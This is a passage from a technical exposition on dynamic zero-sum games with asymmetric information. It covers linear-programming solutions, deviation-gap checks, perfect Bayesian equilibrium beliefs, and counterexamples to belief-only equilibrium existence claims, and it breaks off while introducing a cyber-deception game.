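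Now take $\sigma$ from any optimal solution of the informed player's program and $\tau$ from any optimal solution of the uninformed player's, and let $v$ be the common optimum. The earlier sections showed that $\sigma$ earns at least $v$ against every strategy $\tau'$, and that $\tau$ concedes at most $v$ to every strategy $\sigma'$:

$$\gamma(\sigma',\tau)\;\le\; v\;\le\;\gamma(\sigma,\tau').$$

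Both are therefore security strategies. Together they produce exactly $v$, so neither player gains by deviating alone.

The players do not have to agree on a solution beforehand, because the proof does not depend on how $\sigma$ and $\tau$ were paired. However, the proof requires opposed payoffs, since the same number $v$ must bound what both players get. Conversely, *Structure in the Value Function of Two-Player Zero-Sum Games of Incomplete Information* (2016) notes that any Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game produces the value, so both equilibrium strategies must be security strategies.

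### Measuring the gain from deviating

Code can contain mistakes, and solvers stop within a tolerance of the exact solution, so the computed strategies are worth testing. Once one player's strategy is fixed, the other faces a single-player decision problem that dynamic programming can solve without a linear program.

Fix $\tau$ first. Let $B_k(h)$ be the most that type $k$ can still earn after the public history $h$, whose last state is $s$. It is zero after the last stage, and before that

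$$B_k(h)=\max_a\sum_b\tau(b\mid h)\Big[M^k_s(a,b)+\sum_{s'}q(s'\mid s,a,b)\,B_k(h,a,b,s')\Big].$$

The best reply to $\tau$ earns $\overline v(\tau)=\sum_kp^kB_k(s_1)$ on average. Now fix $\sigma$, which makes the joint weights $Z_h(a,k)$ known numbers. Here $h$ need only record the public states and the informed player's actions. The uninformed player's best reply follows from

$$\ell_h=\min_b\Big[\sum_{k,a}M^k_s(a,b)\,Z_h(a,k)+\sum_{a,s'}q(s'\mid s,a,b)\,\ell_{(h,a,s')}\Big],$$

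and it pays $\underline v(\sigma)=\ell_{s_1}$. The informed player gains $\overline v(\tau)-\gamma(\sigma,\tau)$ by deviating, and the uninformed player gains $\gamma(\sigma,\tau)-\underline v(\sigma)$. The two gains add up to $\overline v(\tau)-\underline v(\sigma)$, so neither can exceed this gap. The value of the game lies between $\underline v(\sigma)$ and $\overline v(\tau)$ even if both strategies are wrong.

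Both recursions use only sums, products and comparisons, so we can round the solver's probabilities to fractions that add up to one and run the test in exact arithmetic. The resulting bounds on the value are rigorous no matter how inaccurate the solver was.

In the two-stage example at even odds, the informed player's optimal strategy has $\underline v(\sigma)=3/4$. If the opponent mistakenly mixes evenly at both stages, each type can earn 1, so $\overline v(\tau)=1$ and the gap is 1/4. If the opponent instead uses the strategy that follows the payoff bounds, neither type can earn more than 3/4, so $\overline v(\tau)=3/4$ and the gap is 0. Simulating the two strategies against each other estimates only $\gamma(\sigma,\tau)$, which cancels out of the gap.

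The test also works on printed strategies. For the intrusion-detection game, *Security Strategies of Both Players in Asymmetric Information Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* lists probabilities to four decimals. With the labels corrected, the attacker's best reply to the listed maintenance strategy leaves the administrator with a payoff of −3.4703. If the attack probabilities are 0.6653, 0.6617 and 0.6875, the administrator's best reply yields −3.4696. The gap between the two payoffs is 0.0007, which rounding explains. The paper misprints the first attack probability as 0.6657. With that value, the administrator could get −3.4670 by always choosing high-level maintenance for a vulnerable system at the first stage, and the gap would be 0.0033.

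### Play after an action of probability zero

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium also requires a belief and optimal play after actions that no type uses. For each of these actions, the informed player's program returns only a row of zeros. Renault allows any belief after such an action. Kartik and Nayyar (2019) do too, in *Upper and Lower Values in Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, and suggest the uniform distribution as one choice.

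The informed player's guarantee holds whatever the uninformed player believes after an unexpected action, but with an arbitrary belief the strategies may not form an equilibrium. Take the variant of the two-stage example in which row U multiplies the later payoffs, but let the factor be three. When the types are equally likely, both open with U and the uninformed player opens with R. At the last stage the uninformed player mixes evenly, so each type earns 3/2. Suppose that an unexpected D made the uninformed player certain that the type is A, so that its best reply at the last stage was R. Type B could then open with D and earn 1 at each stage, for a total of 2 instead of 3/2, so the strategies would not even be a Nash equilibrium.

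The payoff bounds lead to a belief that supports the equilibrium. Consider a game with one public state and an action $a$ that the informed player never plays with $n$ stages to go. The uninformed player still has a list of bounds $u(a)$ for the stages after $a$. Because it can enforce them, $\sum_kp^ku^k(a)\ge V_{n-1}(p)$ at every belief $p$. As a function of $p$, the left-hand side is a plane on or above the value function, but the two may not touch anywhere. If they don't, the bounds are loose enough to permit suboptimal play, possibly even a column that no belief would make optimal because it gives every type of the informed player a higher payoff than another column does.

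We therefore lower the plane until it touches:

$$e=\min_p\Big[\sum_kp^ku^k(a)-V_{n-1}(p)\Big],\qquad \hat u^k=u^k(a)-e.$$

Let $\hat p$ be a belief at which the minimum occurs. After $a$, the uninformed player holds the belief $\hat p$ and enforces the bounds $\hat u$, and the informed player continues with an optimal strategy for the prior $\hat p$. The dual game with fees $u(a)$ has value $-e$, and in it the informed player would choose its type with probabilities $\hat p$.

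We first check that this repair gives no type a new reason to play $a$. The original bounds already made $a$ worth no more than $w^k$ to type $k$, and lowering them cannot make $a$ worth more.

After $a$, the uninformed player's strategy keeps the informed player's expected payoff at the belief $\hat p$ at or below $\sum_k\hat p^k\hat u^k=V_{n-1}(\hat p)$. The informed player's strategy guarantees at least this much, so the expected payoff equals this average, and the uninformed player cannot lower it by deviating. No type $k$ can get more than $\hat u^k$, so every type with $\hat p^k>0$ gets exactly $\hat u^k$ and cannot gain by deviating.

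If $\hat p^k=0$, optimality for the prior $\hat p$ does not restrict how type $k$ plays. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium still requires type $k$ to play a best reply, so we assign it one from the recursion for $B_k$. This does not change the uninformed player's expected cost, because the belief assigns type $k$ probability zero.

Further repairs are necessary only after other actions of probability zero. Suppose that, with $n$ stages to go, the plane of current bounds $w$ touches the value function at the current belief $p$. If $Z$ is optimal for the informed player and $y$ and $u$ satisfy the uninformed player's constraints, then

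$$\begin{aligned}V_n(p)=\sum_kp^kw^k&\ge\sum_{a,k}Z(a,k)\Big[\sum_bM^k(a,b)\,y(b)+u^k(a)\Big]\\&\ge\sum_{a,k,b}Z(a,k)\,M^k(a,b)\,y(b)+\sum_aV_{n-1}\big(Z(a,\cdot)\big)\;\ge\;V_n(p).\end{aligned}$$

All these inequalities must be equalities, so the new bounds touch the value function again after every action of positive probability. The starting bounds touch it at the prior. We work forward from the first stage, repairing the bounds after each action of zero probability. The resulting strategies are optimal after every history, and the beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies, so together they form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

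In the example with the factor of three, type A has earned nothing against R by opening with D and can still gain 3/2. Type B has earned 1 and can still gain 1/2. If $p$ is the belief in type A, the plane is $\tfrac32p+\tfrac12(1-p)=\tfrac12+p$ and the value is $\min(p,1-p)$. The plane exceeds the value by exactly 1/2 at every belief from 0 to 1/2, and by more at higher beliefs. Lowering both bounds by 1/2 gives 1 for type A and 0 for type B, so the uninformed player answers D with L. Opening with D is then worth 1 to either type. The uninformed player must therefore treat the unexpected D as a sign of type B, or at least not as a sign of type A.

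With several public states, the next state carries no news about the type, so the belief after $a$ should not depend on it. Let $r(s')=\sum_by(b)q(s'\mid s,a,b)$ be the probability of reaching $s'$ after $a$, and let $U^k=\sum_{s'}r(s')u^k(a,s')$ be type $k$'s average bound. A single linear program carries out the repair:

$$\max_{p',c}\;\sum_{s'}r(s')\,c(s')-\sum_kp'^kU^k\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(s')\le\sum_kw_i^k(s')\,p'^k\ \text{ for every } s' \text{ and } i,$$

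with $p'$ a probability distribution. Its solution $p'$ is the belief. Dividing the multipliers on the limits by $r(s')$ gives the probabilities of continuing with each stored list. If $r(s')=0$, only a mistake by the uninformed player can lead to $s'$. The uninformed player's own action reveals nothing about the type, so the belief stays where the informed player's action put it, and any list that touches the value function there will do.

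To test for perfect Bayesian equilibrium, we compute the gap again at every history for the game that remains, with the current belief as the prior. We also check that types with belief zero play best replies. The test at the start of the game is still necessary. In the example, answering D with R is optimal for an uninformed player who is certain of type A, so the strategies pass the test after D, and only the test at the start shows that type B can gain 1/2.

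Equilibria constructed by hand also specify a belief after each action. *State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (2024) does this for a zero-sum version of the beer-quiche game, in which the informed player is tough or weak and chooses between two breakfasts. It computes the belief after each choice and the opponent's best reply, then eliminates cases that contradict each other until one equilibrium remains. The calculation must be repeated for each prior. *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium in a zero-sum stopping game with asymmetric foresight* (2026) treats each moment of a continuous-time game as the start of a new game with its own state and belief. In its equilibrium, one type of the informed player never acts. The other may stop immediately with some probability, and otherwise acts so that the opponent's belief follows a prescribed path.

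### What each assumption does

Small changes in what the players see can change the game's value considerably. The table lists the value of the two-stage example under several rules when both types are equally likely, along with the probability that type A opens with U and type B with D in a symmetric optimal strategy.

| Rule | Value | Probability of the rewarding action |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 3/4 | 1/2 |
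| The uninformed player does not see the first action | 1 | 1 |
| A public signal, correct with probability 3/4, follows the first stage | 5/8 | 3/4 |
| Both players see the first payment | 1/2 | 1/2 or more |
| The type switches with probability 1/3 before the last stage | 5/6 | 1 |

The informed player can ignore its opponent's actions, but the uninformed player needs to see the informed player's actions, because a strategy that cannot react to the first action concedes 1.

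The method still works when the uninformed player observes the actions only through a noisy signal, though the value changes. Kartik and Nayyar study games in which the uninformed player receives only a random signal about the hidden state and the previous actions. They prove that the value exists and remains piecewise linear in the belief, provided that the informed player knows everything the uninformed player knows. If the signal $z$ has probability $f(z\mid a,k)$, the joint weight on $z$ and type $k$ is $\sum_af(z\mid a,k)Z(a,k)$, which is still linear in $Z$. The uninformed player's new bounds then depend on $z$ instead of $a$. If the informed player did not know which signal the opponent had received, both players would have private information.

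Kuhn's theorem, which lets us work with behaviour strategies, requires perfect recall, meaning that players remember what they did and saw. Suppose a player names heads or tails twice but has forgotten the first answer by the time of the second. The player wins 1 if the two answers match each other and differ from a single guess the opponent made in advance. By tossing a coin before the game to choose between "heads twice" and "tails twice", the player wins half the time. A behaviour strategy can guarantee no more than 1/4, because the player has to randomise separately each time. The opponent cannot hold the player below 1/2, so the game has no value in behaviour strategies. Kartik and Nayyar likewise guarantee an equilibrium only under perfect recall.

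If the players do not share a common prior, one player's expected gain no longer equals the other's expected loss, so the game is not zero-sum in expectation and duality does not link the two programs. Each program still gives a guarantee under the prior it uses. In the two-stage example, an uninformed player who gives type A probability 1/4 starts with bounds of 2 and 0 and always plays L. If the types are in fact equally likely, this player can lose 1 on average instead of 3/4.

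**Unseen payments.** In the two-type example, the payment at (U,L) or (D,R) reveals the type, and the last stage is then worth nothing. If both players see the first payment, the informed player can guarantee only 1/2 in total, which it could earn in a single stage. The method still applies if we include the payment in the public state, but the probabilities of the next public state then depend on the type.

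If two players each name a whole number and the one with the larger number wins, neither has an optimal strategy and the game has no value. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (2020) notes that finite zero-sum games always have an equilibrium but infinite ones may not. Its sufficient conditions for the infinite case include payoffs that are bounded and continuous in the players' actions. The game also needs a last stage, because backward induction starts there.

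### Public states that depend on the type

So far the odds of the next public state have been the same for every type. If they are $q^k(s'\mid s,a,b)$ instead, the next state is itself a signal about the type. We account for it by multiplying each joint weight by its transition probability. Type $k$ then enters the next stage with the weight $Z(a,k)\,q^k(s'\mid s,a,b)$, and the informed player's program becomes

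$$\begin{aligned}\max_{Z,c,v}\quad&v\\\text{subject to}\quad&\sum_{k,a}M^k_s(a,b)\,Z(a,k)+\sum_{a,s'}c(a,b,s')\ge v&&\text{for every } b,\\&c(a,b,s')\le\sum_kw_i^k(s')\,q^k(s'\mid s,a,b)\,Z(a,k)&&\text{for every } a,b,s',i,\end{aligned}$$

with the usual constraints on $Z$. The transition probabilities are known numbers, so the program remains linear. The continuation variables now depend on $b$, because the uninformed player's action can affect how much the next state reveals. For the same reason, the informed player can no longer ignore the opponent's past actions when it updates the belief.

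In the uninformed player's program, we replace $q$ with $q^k$ in the constraint for type $k$ and keep a separate set of bounds for each $b$. We can no longer use the smaller version, which averaged the bounds over $b$, because the weights would differ between types. The full programs are still duals, so the equilibrium proof does not change.

Suppose the signal in the table is a lamp that lights after the first stage with probability 3/4 if the type is A and 1/4 if it is B, and has no other effect. The best strategy plays U with probability 3/4 as type A and 1/4 as type B, so the weights after U are 3/8 for A and 1/8 for B. If the lamp then lights, the weights become 9/32 and 1/32, the belief in A is 9/10, and this branch adds 1/32 to the value. If it stays dark, both weights are 3/32 and the branch adds 3/32. The two branches after D add the same amounts, so the last stage contributes 1/4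 to the value, and the first stage contributes 3/8.

An informed player who kept to the old strategy and mixed evenly would earn only 1/2. Hiding the type is worth less when the lamp will partly reveal it anyway, so the informed player uses the type more in the first stage.

### When the type itself moves

If the hidden type can change between stages, as in the intrusion-detection game, both programs stay linear and the equilibrium proof still holds, but the informed player's incentives can change. Suppose that the type in the two-stage example switches with probability $r\le1/2$ before the last stage. The value at even odds is then the larger of $3/4$ and $1/2+r$. The informed player should hide the type as before when $r<1/4$ and reveal it completely when $r>1/4$. At $r=1/3$, revealing the type earns $1/2$ in the first stage, and the last stage still earns $1/3$ because the possible switch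 moves the belief back to $2/3$ or $1/3$. At $r=1/2$, the first action gives no information about the next type, so each stage is a separate game.

Renault describes this as the difference between using information and revealing relevant information, which are the same when the type is fixed. For these payoffs and $r=1/3$, Renault cites two independent proofs that the long-run value is 0.4 per stage, compared with 0.25 for a fixed type. Renault also observes that if the type changes independently of the actions, the informed player would gain nothing from learning the whole sequence of types in advance.

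When the type can change, subtracting the expected payoff from the uninformed player's old bounds gives only the average of the new bounds over the next type, so the program has to find the individual bounds. Subtraction would be enough if the type were fixed. After an unused action, the repair must choose a belief about the type before the transition and then apply the transition matrix, because a belief chosen after the transition might be one that no earlier belief could have produced.

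### Private information on both sides

Suppose now that the uninformed player also has a type $l$, drawn independently with prior probability $\rho^l$, and that the payoffs are $M^{kl}(a,b)$. With fixed types and one public state, we can still write a linear program for the whole game:

$$\begin{aligned}\max_{Z,v}\quad&\sum_l\rho^lv^l_{\varnothing}\\\text{subject to}\quad&\sum_{k,a}M^{kl}(a,b)\,Z_h(a,k)+\sum_av^l_{(h,a,b)}\ge v^l_h&&\text{for every } h,b,l,\\&\sum_{a'}Z_{(h,a,b)}(a',k)=Z_h(a,k)&&\text{for every } h,a,b,k.\end{aligned}$$

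Here $\varnothing$ is the empty history, the first weights of type $k$ add up to $p^k$, and $v_h^l$ is zero after the last stage. Each type of the opponent now has its own guarantee, because each type chooses its own best reply. The history must again include the opponent's actions, since they carry information about $l$. The second player has a program of the same form, and the two programs have the same optimal value. The equilibrium proof and the deviation test apply unchanged.

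Backward induction is harder because each player needs the opponent's strategy to update its belief about the opponent's type, and it does not know that strategy. Orpa and Li (2020), in *LP Formulations of sufficient statistic based strategies*, argue that this is a serious obstacle in security problems, where an attacker and a defender do not share their strategies. They use two dual games, one for each player. As in Rosenberg's result, each player then needs only the belief about its own type and a list of numbers for the opponent's types, both of which it can update from its own strategy and the public actions.

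Orpa and Li give linear programs for the starting lists, the strategies and the updates, and allow both types to change with probabilities that depend on both players' actions. The programs grow exponentially with the number of stages, so for long games they solve the game over a series of short windows and bound the resulting loss. Their example is the jamming of an underwater sensor network.

Kartik and Nayyar study what dynamic programming can establish when the players' information differs in more general ways. Both players may be uncertain of the state, and either may not see some of the other's actions. Each player chooses a prescription instead of an action. A prescription is a rule that assigns a mixture of actions to each piece of private information the player might have. In their expanded game, both players remember all past prescriptions, so both can compute the same belief. Backward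 induction over that belief gives the upper and lower values of the expanded game.

The lower and upper values of the expanded game lie between those of the original game. If a player's strategy ignores past prescriptions, the opponent gains nothing from seeing them, because the opponent could work them out from the two strategies. Each player can therefore guarantee at least as much in the expanded game as in the original, and possibly more. If the original game has an equilibrium, all four values are equal.

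With perfect recall, solving the expanded game gives the value of the original game, even where the methods of Ouyang and colleagues and Vasal and colleagues might fail because the fixed point they need at each stage may not exist. But it does not generally give strategies that can be played, because an optimal strategy in the expanded game can depend on the opponent's past prescriptions, which a player in the original game never sees. When one player knows everything, Kartik and Nayyar recover an equilibrium strategy for that player only.

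If the players receive private signals and do not see each other's actions, each must form a belief about the state, a belief about the other's belief, and so on without end. Guan, Shames and Summers (2026), in *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information*, truncate this sequence of beliefs for games with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. Each player keeps a single estimate of the state, of the same dimension as the state, and chooses actions that are linear in it. Each also assumes that the opponent's estimate equals its own.

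Guan and colleagues' algorithm alternates between two passes. The forward pass fixes the strategies and computes how the estimates evolve, and the backward pass fixes the rules for updating the estimates and computes new strategies. The algorithm repeats both passes until their results stop changing. In the two-type example, this kind of alternation between beliefs and strategies cycled forever. Guan and colleagues report convergence in numerical experiments, including a pursuit game with noisy measurements of relative position, but do not prove it.

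They call the result an approximate perfect Bayesian equilibrium. The equilibrium condition compares each strategy only with other linear strategies that use the same kind of estimate, and they acknowledge that linear strategies are not optimal in general. A full test would also consider deviations that use a player's entire history, but this would bring back the infinite chain of beliefs that the restriction was meant to avoid.

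## Strategies that depend only on the public belief

The public history gets longer with every stage, but the public belief stays the same size. In the two-type example, the belief is always a single number, while the number of possible histories grows exponentially. If both players could base their play on the belief alone, backward induction would need only one solution for each belief at each stage, regardless of the history that led to it.

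Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis (2024) recall in *Information Compression in Dynamic Games* that a single decision-maker facing a hidden state loses nothing by choosing actions based only on its belief about the state, instead of on everything it has seen. That belief depends on past actions and observations, but not on the strategy that chose the actions. In a game with a hidden type, the belief also depends on the strategy.

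### Beliefs that no strategy can change

*Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues, 2012) studies two-player games in which the players' payoffs need not be opposed. The paper divides the players' information into a common part, which both know, and a private part for each. Its main assumption is that the common information alone determines the probabilities of the state and of the private information, regardless of the strategies the players used.

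Backward induction then needs little change:

1. For each belief that can arise at the last stage, solve a one-stage game with that belief as the prior, and record what each player expects from it.
2. One stage earlier, add to each outcome the recorded amount at the belief that will follow. New public information determines this belief, so the amount is a known number.
3. Solve these one-stage games, record the results, and repeat back to the first stage.

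Each one-stage game is finite, so it has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Nayyar and colleagues prove that the stage solutions together form an equilibrium of the whole game, so an equilibrium in belief-only strategies always exists under their assumption. There are at most as many one-stage games as common histories, and the number of common histories can grow exponentially with the number of stages. A brute-force search would have to compare all complete plans, and their number grows doubly exponentially.

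In their worked example, the hidden state is 0 or 1. One player sees it exactly, the other sees it correctly with probability 2/3, and both learn each other's observations and actions one stage later. The next belief depends only on the old state and on whether the two actions matched, so it can take just three values. For two stages, the method gives expected costs of 47/60 and 1/3.

The two-type example satisfies the assumption only if its rules are changed, for example by redrawing the type with equal probability before each stage or by hiding the informed player's actions.

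Without the assumption, the argument fails when a player deviates. Nayyar and colleagues consider a player who secretly changes its strategy while its opponent keeps computing the belief from the old one. The deviating player may need to track both the correct belief and the one its opponent uses, so its best reply to a belief-only strategy may not be belief-only.

### Finding strategies and beliefs together

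Ouyang et al. and Vasal et al. avoid this problem in games with independent private types and public actions. A deviating player knows its own type, so it does not need the correct public belief about that type, only the belief the other players act on. As long as all players update that belief by the same fixed rule, some best reply to strategies that depend only on the belief also depends only on it.

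For a game with one informed player and one public state, the problem at each stage is short enough to write out. Let $W^k_{n-1}(p)$ be what type $k$ expects from the last $n-1$ stages if the belief is $p$ and both players use the strategies already computed. With $n$ stages to go, we need mixtures $x$ and $y$ such that each type $k$ uses only actions $a$ that maximise

$$\sum_b M^k(a,b)\,y(b)+W^k_{n-1}\big(\pi(p,x,a)\big),$$

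while $y$ minimises the uninformed player's expected payment at this stage,

$$\sum_{k,a,b}p^kx^k(a)\,M^k(a,b)\,y(b).$$

A type that considers switching to another action takes the beliefs $\pi(p,x,a)$ as given, because the uninformed player interprets every action through the equilibrium mixture $x$. Since we are also solving for $x$, the stage is a fixed-point problem in which $x$ must be a best reply to the beliefs it produces.

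Ouyang and colleagues allow any number of players, a public state, private states that change with the actions, and noisy public signals about the private states. For each stage and belief, their algorithm looks for a stage equilibrium together with a belief update rule consistent with it under Bayes' rule. If it finds both in every case, the result is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. They judge one such step to be about as hard as finding a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of a two-stage game.

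The strategies in this version also use a second belief, computed as if the players had fixed their actions in advance. The actions then reveal nothing about the types, and only the public signals and the laws of motion matter. The second belief rules out private states that could not have occurred under any strategy. The players could otherwise believe in such states after an unexpected action, when Bayes' rule is undefined.

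Vasal and colleagues split the calculation into two passes. The backward pass starts at the last stage and solves the fixed-point problem for every possible belief, producing a table of each type's mixture at each stage and belief. The forward pass starts from the prior, looks up the first mixtures, then updates the belief by Bayes' rule after each action and looks up the next mixtures. It treats an action of probability zero as uninformative.

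Whenever the backward pass succeeds, the two passes provably yield a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, even if a deviating player may use the full history. Conversely, every equilibrium whose strategies depend only on the public belief solves the stage problem at the beliefs that arise in that equilibrium.

Their public goods game illustrates the method. In each of two periods, two players decide whether to pay for a good that is worth 1 to each of them if either pays. Paying costs a player 0.2 with probability 0.9 and 1.2 otherwise, and each player knows only its own cost. In one equilibrium, player 1 never pays in the first period and player 2 pays exactly when its cost is low, which reveals its cost. A low-cost player 2 prefers to pay because it earns 1.6 in total by paying in both periods, but only 0.9 if it doesn't pay in the first and is taken for a high-cost player.

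Neither of these theorems guarantees that the stage problem has a solution. The usual existence proofs require payoffs that vary continuously with the strategies, and here they can jump. Ouyang and colleagues give an example with two transmitters that share a channel and may each hold a data packet. Suppose transmitter 1 holds a packet at the last stage and believes that transmitter 2 holds one with probability 1/2. Transmitter 1's expected payoff is 0 if transmitter 2 believes that transmitter 1 holds a packet with probability just below 2/3, but 1 if that probability is 2/3, because transmitter 2 then stays silent.

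They prove existence for a class of games in which actions do not affect the private states and a player's private information does not affect its own payoff. In these games, all players can ignore their private information. For their general model, they conjecture that a belief-only equilibrium always exists. It would be enough to find one perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which any two histories with the same belief lead to the same play.

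### No solution at even odds

The two-type example has no such equilibrium when it lasts two stages and the types are equally likely. The example satisfies the assumptions of both general models, because they allow a player to have only one possible type and allow types to stay fixed.

Let $y$ be the probability that the uninformed player chooses L at the first stage, and let $t_U$ and $t_D$ be the probabilities of L at the second stage after U and after D. At the last stage, type A earns the probability of L by playing U, and type B earns the probability of R by playing D. Over both stages, the types therefore expect

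| First action | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| U | $y+t_U$ | $1-t_U$ |
| D | $t_D$ | $(1-y)+(1-t_D)$ |

Write $d=t_D-t_U$. Type A gains $y-d$ by opening with U instead of D, and type B gains $1-y-d$ by opening with D instead of U. At the last stage, the uninformed player must choose R if the belief in type A is above 1/2 and L if it is below. At exactly 1/2 it may choose any mixture, but a belief-only strategy must use the same mixture after both actions. If the informed player uses both actions at the first stage, this leaves three cases:

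| Belief in A | $d$ | A's gain from U | B's gain from D | Best replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher after U | 1 | $y-1$ | $-y$ | A always plays D, or B always plays U |
| Higher after D | −1 | $y+1$ | $2-y$ | A always plays U and B always plays D |
| 1/2 after both | 0 | $y$ | $1-y$ | A always plays U, or B always plays D |

Each row leads to a contradiction. In the first row, the two gains sum to −1, so at least one type strictly prefers the action named in the last column, and U then cannot make type A more likely. In the second row, the best replies make type A more likely after U, not after D. In the third row, both types must mix in the same way to keep the belief at 1/2, but $y$ and $1-y$ cannot both be zero, so at least one type will not mix.

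In the remaining case, both types always open with the same action. If that action is U, the uninformed player opens with R, so $y=0$. Type A is then willing to play U only if $d\le 0$, and type B only if $d\ge 1$. No belief after the unexpected D can satisfy both conditions. The argument for D is the same with the types and actions exchanged. So there is no belief-only equilibrium, whatever mixture the uninformed player uses at belief 1/2 and whatever it believes after an unused action.

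If play can depend on the first action itself, the third row has a solution. Both types are willing to mix when $y=d$ and $1-y=d$, which gives $y=d=1/2$. This is the strategy found earlier from the payoff bounds.

Only the uninformed player's strategy needs to depend on more than the public belief. The informed player's linear program uses the average payoff over types, which varies continuously with the belief. The fixed-point problem uses each type's own payoff, which can jump. As the belief passes 1/2, type A's payoff falls from 1 to 0 and type B's rises from 0 to 1, but these jumps cancel in the average.

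At other priors, the outcome depends on which solution the backward pass returned for the last stage. With a prior of 2/5, the equilibrium found earlier has the uninformed player mix evenly at belief 1/2 and play L at belief 1/4, and a belief-only strategy can do both. But the even mixture at belief 1/2 is needed for every prior strictly between 1/3 and 2/3 except 1/2. If a solver had returned L at that belief, which is also optimal for the last stage alone, the stage before would have no solution for any of these priors.

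Recording the first action in the public state would restore an equilibrium in the two-stage game, because belief-only strategies may depend on the public state. In longer games, this record would have to grow with the history, and the method would lose its main advantage.

### An existence theorem that fails the test

Vasal (2020), in *Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information*, states that a belief-only equilibrium always exists in the model of Vasal and colleagues, and that the stage problem has a solution at every belief. The two-type example satisfies the theorem's hypotheses because the sets of types and actions are finite, the players see all actions, and they do not see their payoffs during play. The theorem is therefore false as stated, and the example also shows where the proof fails.

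The proof first requires every action to have at least some small probability $\varepsilon$, so that Bayes' rule always applies. It then considers only strategies that prescribe the same play after any two histories that lead to the same belief. It uses Glicksberg's fixed-point theorem to find an equilibrium within this set for each $\varepsilon$, and takes the limit of these equilibria as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero to be the equilibrium of the original game.

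Glicksberg's theorem requires a compact and convex set, but the set of strategies that depend only on the public belief is neither. Compactness fails because two beliefs can differ along a sequence of strategies and agree in the limit. Suppose that type A plays U and type B plays D, each with a probability that falls towards 1/2, and that the uninformed player always chooses L with probability 1/4 after U and 3/4 after D. At each point in the sequence, U and D produce different beliefs, so the responses may differ. In the limit both beliefs are 1/2 but the responses still differ, so the limit is not in the set. Vasal's argument for compactness treats beliefs that differ along such a sequence as if they must also differ in the limit.

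Convexity fails for a similar reason. With the same responses, the strategies form a belief-only pair if type A plays U with probability 0.6 and type B plays U with probability 0.4, and also if these probabilities are exchanged. In the average of the two pairs, both types play U half the time, and the uninformed player again responds differently to equal beliefs.

The equilibrium does not exist even for small positive $\varepsilon$. With the minimum probabilities, type A's gain from U is $y-(1-\varepsilon)d$ and type B's gain from D is $1-y-(1-\varepsilon)d$. If U makes type A more likely, then $d=1-2\varepsilon$, and the gains add up to $1-2(1-\varepsilon)(1-2\varepsilon)$. This sum is negative for every $\varepsilon$ below 0.19, so one type again prefers an action that contradicts the belief. The other two cases fail as they did above.

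Vasal's argument also requires each player to have a belief-only best reply. To support this, Vasal cites a lemma from Vasal and colleagues that belief-only strategies can produce any combination of expected payoffs that general strategies can. But a strategy can produce the equilibrium payoff and still be exploitable, as playing each action with equal probability at both stages was in the two-type example. Vasal and colleagues warn that the lemma does not extend to equilibria, because the belief-only strategies that match the payoffs of general strategies depend on what all the players do, and a deviation by one player can change them all.

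The last step of the proof infers from one equilibrium that the stage problem has a solution at every belief, but the converse theorem it cites covers only the beliefs that arise in that equilibrium. In the three-stage version of the example, suppose the belief starts at 1/2 and, at the first stage, type A plays U and type B plays D, each with probability 0.6. The belief then moves to 0.6 or 0.4. Both players can continue with belief-only strategies so that each type earns exactly 1 in total, and this is an equilibrium. Play never reaches belief 1/2 with two stages to go, where the stage problem has no solution, so a belief-only equilibrium can exist even though the backward pass cannot finish.

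Vasal acknowledges that the payoffs in the stage problem can be discontinuous and proposes comparing the result with existence theorems for discontinuous games. The paper also cites a 2017 University of Michigan thesis for existence in zero-sum games. Since the two-type example is zero-sum, any existence result for zero-sum games must rest on further assumptions or a wider class of strategies.

Vasal and colleagues had said earlier that an equilibrium is not guaranteed to exist, and they give a sufficient condition for small games with two types and two actions per player. The condition is that wherever a type's gain from one action over the other jumps, the gain is either zero at that point or keeps the same sign nearby. The two-type example violates the corresponding condition. When both types mix with the same probabilities, type A's gain from U is $y$, but it drops to $y-1$ as soon as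 U makes type A slightly more likely. The condition is not necessary, however, because their public goods game also violates it and still has an equilibrium.

### Published counterexamples and approximate equilibria

A published example also disproves the conjecture of Ouyang and colleagues. Tang, Tavafoghi and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing*, study teams whose members observe different local states and share them with a delay. A team may have only one member, so the model includes ordinary players. They prove that an equilibrium always exists if each team condenses only its private information and keeps the full public history. They also give an example in which no equilibrium exists when the teams reduce the public history to beliefs and recent events as well. *Information Compression in Dynamic Games* identifies this example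 as a disproof of the conjecture. Hamidreza Tavafoghi and Demosthenis Teneketzis co-wrote both the 2021 paper and the one that proposed the conjecture.

Economists knew of this problem earlier. Tang and colleagues report that Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole studied games with public actions and fixed private types, and found an example with no equilibrium in strategies that depend only on the public belief. Maskin and Tirole proposed using limits of approximate equilibria instead.

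This works in the two-type example. Let type A play U and type B play D at the first stage, each with probability 0.51, so that the belief in type A is 0.51 after U and 0.49 after D. The uninformed player mixes evenly at first, then chooses L with probability 1/4 at belief 0.51 and 3/4 at belief 0.49. Neither type can gain by changing its play, and the uninformed player can gain only 0.005. Moving the probabilities closer to 1/2 makes this gain as small as we like. Because the two beliefs differ slightly, a strategy that depends only on the belief can still respond to the first action. In the limit the beliefs are equal, and the resulting equilibrium is not belief-only.

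*Information Compression in Dynamic Games* also studies when players can base their strategies on a summary of the history instead of the full history. For summaries defined without reference to the players' strategies, such as the latest observation or a count of past actions, it gives one condition under which at least one equilibrium remains and a stronger one that preserves all Nash equilibrium payoffs. These results do not cover the public belief, because computing it with Bayes' rule requires the players' strategies. Tang and colleagues leave open whether any summary that depends on the strategies can offer similar guarantees in general games.

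## When the players' payoffs are not opposed

The two players' linear programs fit together because whatever one player gains, the other loses. Many security problems are different. Huang and Zhu (2018), in *Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception*, describe a computer user who can request extra access rights and a defender who permits or restricts such requests. The user is either an attacker or a legitimate user, and the defender does not know which. An attacker's gain is the defender's loss, but a legitimate user and the defender gain or lose together. With every amount set to 1, the payoffs are as follows, the user's first:

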